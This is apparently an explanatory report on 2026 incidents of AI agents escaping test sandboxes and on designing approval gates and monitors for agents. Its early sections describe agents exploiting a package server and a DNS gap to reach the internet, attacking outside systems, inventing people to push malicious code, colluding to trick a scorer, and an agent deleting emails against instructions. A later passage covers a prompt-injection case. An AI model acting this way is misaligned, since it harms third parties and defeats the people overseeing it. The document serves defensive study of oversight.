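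Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of the incidents. It now plans to monitor test records continuously and check its partners more strictly. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The case for an operational failure is convincing, since the models used basic techniques over an open connection and had no barrier to defeat. But alignment is harder to discount in the four Opus runs, because a model that continues after identifying its target as real has a fault that firewall settings don't explain.

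AISI deliberately left its agents' internet access open so that they could download tools. Its sandbox separated the agents from AISI's own systems, as intended, and no agent tried to break out. Nothing comparable protected the rest of the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

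AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but it acknowledges that in several cases people's vigilance prevented harm that no technical barrier would have stopped. It stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. For these tests, it is adding detailed network controls and live monitoring that can block an action, and staff will now have to justify internet access each time they grant it. In its account of the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet.

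Models took unsanctioned action in one in 12 AISI runs and about one in 23,500 Anthropic runs. The rates are not comparable because AISI ran a single hard challenge with an open connection, while Anthropic searched every run in which a model might have reached the internet.

### Isolation that agents got past

The July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was different because OpenAI had a working boundary. Each agent ran in a separate sandbox with no direct internet connection. Agents got software packages from an internal server, which fetched them from outside. OpenAI explains in an August 2026 technical report that agents found previously unknown flaws in this server and used it to reach the internet.

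On 9 July, one agent got past two layers of containment. It gained administrator rights on the machine that ran its sandbox and then tried to connect to the internet. The network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent could still reach the package server, which had an outside connection, and got out through it. Even if an allowlist contains only one internal address, an agent that can take over the machine at that address gains every connection the machine has.

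The server also undid the separation between sandboxes, because agents used it to leave one another messages and build on each other's findings. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In his summary of that work, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents were on the shared channel. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI describes agents searching for the answers to their test, while Greenblatt emphasizes a long joint effort to trick the program that scored it.

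At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 parts of the live dataset service, took production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also misused an account at another company and a customer's application on a third company's platform. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) shows that OpenAI missed several chances to stop this earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led staff to a test run that was using the package server in the same way, but they decided not to stop the run. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and blocked the flaws it knew about,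 then resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again through a flaw OpenAI had not known about.

When OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, it stopped the test, began cutting the sandboxes' outside connections and removed the package server from the environment. Five days later it halted all work on the research model mainly responsible. OpenAI's new design runs high-risk code in virtual machines, which are harder to break out of, and puts two separate layers of network control around them. It also forbids indirect internet access through other services. OpenAI says preliminary results from its own experiments indicate that an automated reviewer in its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

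OpenAI's next failure came on 20 September, during training rather than a security test. An agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, not a live connection. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's explanation that there was a gap in its filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses. The proxy blocked the agent from contacting a public chatbot directly, but the agent found the gap and used it to send the chatbot its questions.

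The known effect was slight. After a successful trial question, the agent sent 18 more, most of them containing clues from its task. OpenAI responded extensively because its safety case for the training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It added two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped the agent, and limited DNS queries to a short list. It also abandoned training of that model and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own system to look for other gaps.

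### Testing the boundary and watching it

The automatic tests that Davidovich and colleagues run before each task would very probably have caught Anthropic's fault, because one attempt to open a website from inside the sandbox would have succeeded. Anthropic lists a check of all internet routes among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. A test of DNS lookups might also have exposed OpenAI's September gap. AISI chose to leave its connection open, so there was no fault for a test to find.

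The same tests would not have prevented the July break-in, because the sandboxes had no direct connection and would have passed. If an agent can find new flaws, the owner has to reduce the number of services the sandbox can reach and assume the agent may take over any that remain. OpenAI now plans to have its own models regularly attack its research environment, which could find such flaws first. According to Axios, researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. It is too early to know whether OpenAI's extra layers of security will work.

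When a boundary fails, the damage depends partly on how soon somebody notices:

| Incident | Start | Discovery | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | April | 23–24 July | A review of old records, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8 July, when agents reached the internet | 19–20 July | An alert about other activity inside OpenAI, after Hugging Face had announced a break-in |
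| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | General monitoring of data leaving the system |
| OpenAI, training run | 20 September | About 15 minutes later | Monitoring of the training run |

The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions themselves. The September alert was fast, but Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and that a person stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. An alarm on the network boundary therefore needs a tested way to cut the connection.

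Agents in ordinary jobs have no instructions to attack anything, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. But many of these actions began when an agent met an obstacle in its task, and ordinary jobs have obstacles too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that group. Two of Anthropic's three incidents began when a model could not reach its simulated target. The September agent had a search tool that returned unrelated results. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to complete a spreadsheet could not open the linked files, and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet by attacking the package server.

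A sandbox can create such obstacles itself. In *Permission Denied*, agents hit a blocked action in 14.4% of attempts at tasks the strict policy left unaffected and 67.8% of attempts at tasks it made impossible. The agents were mostly looking for another way to finish their work, and nothing in the study suggests that they attacked anything. Still, an owner who tightens a sandbox should check that the job can still be done there. If Marlow's invoice sits on a server that the accounts agent can't reach, the agent needs an easy way to stop and tell the clerk.

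## Human approval: what to ask about and what to show

An approval gate makes the accounts agent wait for the clerk's decision before it does something it isn't allowed to do alone, such as paying an invoice above its payment limit. How much this protects the company depends on which actions need her approval and what information she sees when deciding.

### From request to payment

Suppose the company changes its policy so that the gateway sends any payment above $5,000 to the clerk, where it used to refuse the payment outright. Marlow Paper's invoice for $12,000 arrives, and the agent asks to pay it:

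1. **Hold.** The gateway keeps the request away from the payment service.
2. **Describe.** The gateway shows the clerk the supplier, the invoice, the amount and the account number, and points out any difference from the supplier register. It takes these values from the request itself, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary.
3. **Decide.** The clerk allows or denies the payment. If she doesn't answer within a set time, the gateway refuses it.
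4. **Bind.** The gateway stores her approval with a fingerprint of the exact tool name and arguments she saw. The approval covers this payment, once.
5. **Execute.** Before it forwards the request, the gateway compares the request with the fingerprint. If they match, it adds the payment credential.
6. **Log.** The gateway records what the clerk saw, what she decided and when, and what the payment service returned.

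Approval has to come before the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person "in the loop" has no meaningful control if she is shown the wrong evidence or consulted only after the change has happened. A message telling the clerk that the agent has just paid $12,000 is useful for an audit, but it isn't an approval gate.

The binding in steps 4 and 5 makes the clerk's approval lapse if the action changes. For example, the payment service might go down briefly after she approves, and the agent might read another email before it tries again. If the second attempt contains a different account number, she hasn't approved it, and the gateway must request her approval again. It should do this even for a change that looks trivial, because it can't determine which details she relied on. When the action is to send a file, the fingerprint must cover the file's contents as well as its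 name. An approval should also lapse when the facts behind it change, which is the purpose of commit-time authorization.

### Why an instruction to ask first is not a gate

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw began clearing Summer Yue's inbox even though it was supposed to wait for her approval. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can manage email and calendars, and Yue directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her post about it: "I couldn't stop it from my phone."

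Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text a model can work from at one time. OpenClaw then compacted the context, replacing earlier text with a shorter version. Yue says this removed her instruction. The agent carried on with the cleanup and, by its own later account, trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

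Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she told the agent to stop twice, in different words, and finally ran to the computer and shut down its processes. The account is based on her own posts and screenshots. The explanation about compaction is also hers, though it fits how such agents work.

Afterwards the agent apologized and saved a rule in its memory file that it must get explicit approval. Text in that file survives compaction, so the agent is less likely to lose the rule, but the model still has to read it and comply. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) takes the incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

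An approval gate in front of the mail service would have held every deletion for approval, regardless of what remained in the model's context. A credential that allowed the agent to read email but not delete it would also have prevented the deletions. Yue's commands to stop had the same weakness as her original instruction, because they were also messages to the model. A dependable stop control has to act on something outside the model, for example by cancelling its credentials or ending its processes, and the user has to be able to reach it from anywhere.

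### Choosing which actions to hold

If the gateway held every email for the clerk's approval before the accounts agent could read it, she would save time by reading the emails herself. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, suggest sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they do if they are wrong. Software then applies the company's rules in a fixed order, first blocking whatever a deny rule covers, then letting through whatever an allow rule covers, and sending the rest to a person.

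For the accounts agent, the sorting might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Damage if wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier email or look up an invoice | Nothing to undo | Low | Allow |
| File an email in another folder | Yes | Low | Allow |
| Pay a matching invoice of up to $5,000 to the registered account | Only with the supplier's help | Limited | Allow |
| Pay more than $5,000 | Only with the supplier's help | High | Ask |
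| Email a document outside the company | No | Depends on the document | Ask |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | High | Ask |
| Delete invoice records | Perhaps, from a backup | High | Deny |

The earlier policy denied any tool call its rules didn't cover, while this one sends those calls to a person. If the policy's author forgets a harmless tool, the clerk is asked whether to allow it and the agent doesn't fail. But every gap in the rules now gives her more questions to answer.

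Reversibility is hard to judge, partly because it can depend on how the action is carried out, as it did with the two ways of deleting a volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. In the row about bank details, anyone with access to the register can change the number back, but that won't recover a payment that has gone to a thief in the meantime, so the rating has to take into account what the action makes possible. Reading changes nothing, but the agent keeps what it has read, so a company should rate reading by where the information could go next.

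Because technical tool names don't help a clerk with any of this, Yan groups actions by consequences that people without a software background can recognize: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and opening private information. These categories are only a starting point for the accounts agent. Its whole job is to spend money, so the company still needs the payment limit.

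Huang and Zhou present their scheme as a design pattern and did not measure its effect. They warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain. The scheme also rates actions one at a time, so, like a policy engine, it can miss actions that are harmful only in combination.

### The request that looks harmless

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the accounts agent's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

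That request looks acceptable because the agent may send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The user can recognize the problem only if she knows where the file's contents came from and compares that with her original restriction. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

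The proposed remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, combines a monitor with an approval screen. The monitor records the agent's actual tool calls and their effects, not the agent's description of them. The approval screen then shows what the monitor has recorded.

The monitor keeps track of where each file came from. If the agent writes a new file $z'$ after reading files $z_1, \dots, z_k$, the monitor assumes that any of them may have contributed to it. With $L(z)$ standing for all the sources behind file $z$, the rule is

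$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1) \cup L(z_2) \cup \dots \cup L(z_k).$$

So `report.csv` inherits the raw invoice rows as a source, even if the agent renames or reformats them. Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's restrictions. It returns a verdict of allowed, violation, or unknown (meaning its record is incomplete).

The approval screen shows the user's restriction word for word and puts the file's history beside the exact tool, file and recipient. Directly above the buttons is a short statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give it to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the user has to decide whether sending the file would break her restriction. She can check the statement by opening the recorded events it is based on.

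### What the four approval screens achieved

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 people, with 20 using each of four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The first interface was a plain prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a complete chronological log of events. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence.

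| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Questions about the action answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the plain prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the plain prompt. Showing the exact arguments accounts for about half of that drop and is easy to do, because the gateway already has them.

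The benefit of arranging the facts is much less certain. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, though it did seem to save about five seconds per decision.

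The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files.

Some of the fall in unsafe approvals may have come from participants refusing more requests of every kind. They refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests with the ledger and 10 with the plain prompt. But unsafe approvals fell by far more than mistaken refusals rose, so most of the improvement came from participants distinguishing unsafe requests from legitimate ones more accurately.

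Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media, and no real money or data was at stake. They did not register their analysis in advance, and they don't say whether they assigned people to the interfaces at random. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than a clerk would see at work. People probably check more carefully when unsafe requests are common, so office workers might do worse than the participants.

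### Letting the monitor block actions

In the screen test, Hossain and colleagues assumed that the statement shown to the participant was correct. In a separate test without people, they checked whether the monitor could find violations on its own. It detected 107 of 120 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. On 120 harmless requests, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

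They also used the monitor as an automatic gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. An agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, caused an unauthorized effect in 52 of 120 attacked runs (43.3%) without the gate and in 6 (5.0%) with it. A second small model gave a similar result. With the gate, each agent completed only four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

Without source tracking, the monitor caught only 60.0% of cumulative violations. When part of the record was missing, as it might be in a company whose tools don't all report what they do, the monitor caught 63.8%, and the gate blocked so many uncertain requests that the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. Attacks designed to evade the monitor reduced detection to 75.0%. All of these tests used scenarios the researchers scripted.

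This monitor partly solves the problem of permitted calls that produce a forbidden result. It tracks files, recipients and permissions, so it covers the leak to the auditor. A company would still need a running total to catch split payments.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that a software monitor should block the violations it can identify and pass the "unknown" cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. In their test, a person would have reviewed only 8 of 240 requests, but would not have seen the seven violations that the monitor wrongly classified as safe.

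### What approval costs in attention

The decision times give a rough idea of what approval costs. If a clerk handles 100 requests a day, the plain prompt takes

$$100 \times 16.3 \text{ s} = 1630 \text{ s} \approx 27 \text{ minutes},$$

and the ledger takes

$$100 \times 33.2 \text{ s} = 3320 \text{ s} \approx 55 \text{ minutes}.$$

These estimates use medians, so a few requests that need a phone call would raise the total considerably. They also leave out the time she loses by interrupting other work. Participants found the fuller screens more tiring too, rating the workload at 43.0 out of 100 for the ledger and 27.3 for the plain prompt.

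Suppose that 2 of the 100 requests are unsafe. At the study's rates, the clerk would approve about one unsafe request a day with the plain prompt and one every two days with the ledger. She would also wrongly refuse about 14 legitimate requests a day with the ledger, compared with 8 with the plain prompt. The reduction in unsafe approvals may justify an extra half hour of her time and six more delayed jobs if an unsafe request could empty a bank account, but may not if the worst result would be a misfiled email.

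Choosing carefully which requests need approval helps more. The accounts agent pays about 30 invoices a week. If five of them exceed $5,000, the clerk can review those five on the fuller screen in under three minutes, which leaves her time to phone a supplier when something looks odd.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on websites with dark patterns, designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A site might tick a consent box in advance or add an extra item to the shopping basket. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For another eight, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and could let it continue or reject its actions.

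People avoided the manipulation more often when supervising the agent in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. (Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 tasks, but their own results support this only if the four ties count as improvements.) The agent deserves part of the credit. When Operator did the same tasks without supervision, it avoided the manipulation in 11 and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Those five show best what the person contributed:

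| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting chosen in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded consent box | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each figure comes from only 10 to 12 people, so the fall in the last row could easily be chance. The first two improvements are large and suggest that a pause at the right moment makes people look at something they would otherwise click past. Participants nearly always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it.

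Participants were much less alert between those pauses. They tended to follow the agent's path and ignore the rest of the page. One said of the alternatives to a product the agent had picked, "I did not even see other ones." They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent made its choices. Many of their successes came from stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, which is a sound precaution but leaves the task unfinished.

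This is a reason for an approval gate to stop the agent at chosen points and show the approver the options it did not choose. If two suppliers are called Marlow, a clerk approving a payment to one of them needs to know that the other exists.

### Clearer records and false confidence

A better explanation of an agent's work can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a study of Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web and records its steps. Twelve employees of a large technology company checked eight of its finished answers, half of them wrong. Four answers came with the ordinary record of text and screenshots. The other four came with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked whether each requirement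 was met, and linked everything to the evidence.

Participants who correctly spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the other display. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% compared with 72.9%. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not reduce the most dangerous kind of error. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.82 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 3.64.

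The green tick marks may be one reason. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent was wrong about having met it. One participant explained a verdict by saying that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. The study was small and dealt with finished answers, not actions awaiting approval, but the same risk applies to any approval screen that repeats the agent's claims about itself.

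The ledger avoids that fault by taking its facts from the monitor, and participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. But Hossain and colleagues used only correct statements. They acknowledge that a wrong statement could mislead a reviewer in the same way, and that whether reviewers notice should be tested.

Careful checking doesn't always help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. A clerk could check the amount, date and supplier's name on Marlow's invoice, feel that she had been thorough, and never compare the account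 number with the register. The gateway can make that comparison and show her the result on the screen.

### What EU law requires

For some uses of AI, human oversight is a legal duty. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the act classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

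- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The oversight measures in Article 14 must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where in most cases two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

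These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists, including recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably falls outside Article 14, while one that sorts job applications would fall within it.

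Agents will make the last two abilities on the list hard to provide. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people struggle to follow systems that work faster than they do and hand tasks to other agents. It also says that emergency stops and reversals may not always work, since some actions are irreversible. Yue could not interrupt her agent by telling it to stop, and a working stop button would have saved only the emails the agent had not yet reached. The paper adds that effective oversight may require so many resources that it undermines the reason for using an agent, its ability to work on its own.

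## Approval fatigue: how often people catch a dangerous request

Suppose the clerk has approved forty genuine payments to Marlow Paper, and the forty-first would go to a thief's account. She might approve it out of habituation, which means responding less to something as it keeps happening. After forty nearly identical prompts, she clicks "allow" without reading. She might also approve it because dangerous requests are rare. If nearly every request is harmless, she has good reason to expect that this one is too, even when it is the first of the day. Or the prompt may not give her enough information to judge. If it shows the supplier and the amount but not the account number, she could read every word and still miss the fraud.

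The term "approval fatigue" usually covers several causes that need different remedies. Cutting the number of prompts should reduce habituation. It also makes dangerous requests less rare among the remaining prompts, but only if the prompts removed are harmless. It doesn't make an opaque prompt easier to understand.

These problems are older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite three studies of earlier software. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed Android apps. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accepted consent dialogs with little thought when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effectiveness of browser security warnings depended strongly on their design, which is encouraging because it means people don't ignore every warning.

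### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment on how people answer an agent's requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a study environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

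Anthropic compared the testers with its automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

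| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either a tester or the reviewer had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the reviewer alone. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed and 15% of those it caught, so a company can't assume that a person will notice what an automated reviewer overlooks. But these testers were answering a steady stream of prompts, and someone who sees only a few requests a day might do better.

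The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the decline, but so could the rarity of dangerous commands, since fifty harmless prompts in a row are evidence that the next one is harmless. Tiredness may also have contributed.

The early figure is more worrying. Five out of six testers approved the dangerous command before they had seen many prompts, so getting used to prompts during the session can explain only part of the failure. At these rates, even if a company replaced its reviewers every hour, they would still miss about 83% of dangerous commands. The testers may already have had the habit of clicking "allow" from other work, though.

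People have caught a larger share of bad requests in studies where such requests were common. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half of all requests were unsafe, and participants who saw the plain prompt refused 45.0% of the unsafe ones. In Yan's experiment, 7 of an agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who approved each action separately refused 59.7% of the prompts for those seven. This pattern fits the idea that people are less careful when bad requests are rare, but the evidence is weak because the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and screens. A proper test would vary only the share of dangerous requests, which none of these studies did.

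### How far to trust the 13.6%

The catch rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 13.6%. Anthropic's testers had nothing of their own at stake, and might have read more carefully if a wrong click could have deleted their work. But most users presumably see a dangerous command much less often than once a session, and nobody is evaluating them while they work, which could make them less alert.

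The gap is so wide that a fairly large error would not close it. If people with their own projects at risk caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of those commands.

The comparison with the automated reviewer is less reliable because the experiment didn't measure how often the testers or the reviewer refused harmless commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Each tester also faced only one dangerous command, so the results can't show whether a few people are consistently good at catching them and the rest are not. Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous but gives no examples.

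Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment in the announcement that made the automated reviewer the default for many of its customers. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which gives some protection against bias, but a replication by someone with no product to sell would be stronger evidence. Willison (2026), an independent developer, responded in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's. He accepts that people who must constantly click "OK" won't keep an agent safe, but points out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through.

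### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate can't support that conclusion on its own. Let $p$ be the share of requests that are dangerous, $d$ the share of dangerous requests that a person refuses, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that the person refuses. The approval rate is then

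$$A = (1-p)(1-f) + p(1-d).$$

Suppose 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only those five and so approves 99.5% of requests. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, as the testers did, and never refuses a harmless one approves 99.9%. The two approval rates are almost the same, even though the second reviewer approves about 4.3 of the 5 dangerous requests.

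Real users also refuse harmless requests, perhaps because they changed their minds or would rather do the job another way. The table shows how reviewers of very different quality can produce the same 97%.

| Reviewer | Harmless requests refused, of 995 | Dangerous requests approved, of 5 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every dangerous request | 0 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Catches 13.6% | 0 | 4.3 | 99.9% |
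| Catches every dangerous request | 25 | 0 | 97.0% |
| Catches 13.6% | 29 | 4.3 | 97.0% |

The difference between the 93% and 97% figures is equally hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer actions they wanted to refuse. Users who turn the prompts off are also no longer counted, which changes the group being measured. To measure how well people review requests, a company has to know which requests were dangerous, either by planting some, as Anthropic's experiment did, or by examining approved actions afterwards.

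Anthropic has better evidence from how its users respond to plans. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before starting a larger job, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people don't accept plans automatically, but we can't tell from the difference whether they read the permission prompts. Users can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, and poor plans are probably much more common than dangerous commands.

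Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either worked in that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can run almost anything on a computer. Turning off a prompt takes a deliberate choice, so these figures are stronger evidence than the approval rate that people find the prompts a burden. Some of these users may have had a good reason, such as running the agent in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it.

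When dangerous requests are rare, careless approval can even be reasonable. If only 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, then at the rates in Hossain and colleagues' study, people using the fullest screen would catch about 1.5 more of them than people using the plain prompt. Reading the fullest screen for all 1,000 requests would take an extra 4.7 hours, or roughly three hours for each additional dangerous request caught.

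### Deadlines and growing trust

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they answer permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

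Some interviewees' explanations sound like habituation. One had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all began to look alike. Others described pressure to deliver. A developer with three hours to finish a job said they wouldn't read anything, but would test the result and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush. A third complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

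Delivery pressure can make a rested person skip reviewing even the first prompt of the day, so reducing the number of prompts won't fully solve the problem. It may help to choose an approver who isn't waiting for the work to finish. If the clerk's manager judges her by how quickly she clears invoices, she has a reason to approve payments, and a colleague in another department would not have that reason. Salerno and colleagues did not test such an arrangement.

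They conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure and should not count as a stable preference. If the clerk approved forty payments because she was busy, software that learns from its users' past answers would be wrong to infer that she wants such payments to go through automatically.

Of the practitioners, 76.6% also said they look more closely when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain more privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly a third said they reduce their oversight once an agent has proved reliable. Rationing attention this way makes sense if people can recognize a risky request at a glance, but Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they can. In it, 86% of testers approved a command that was supposed to be clearly dangerous.

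Seven in ten respondents to the survey also said that they pay close attention to permissions, but this is limited evidence of what they actually do. They were describing their own behavior, and because they volunteered, many may care about the subject more than most developers do. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic tested different people. But a company that wants to know whether its staff read approval prompts will learn more by testing them than by asking them.

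### Requests that nobody could judge

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. In 158 of these, the agent had done confirmed harm in real use, such as wiping a drive or erasing personal documents. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and the remaining 83 described a weakness without showing its effect.

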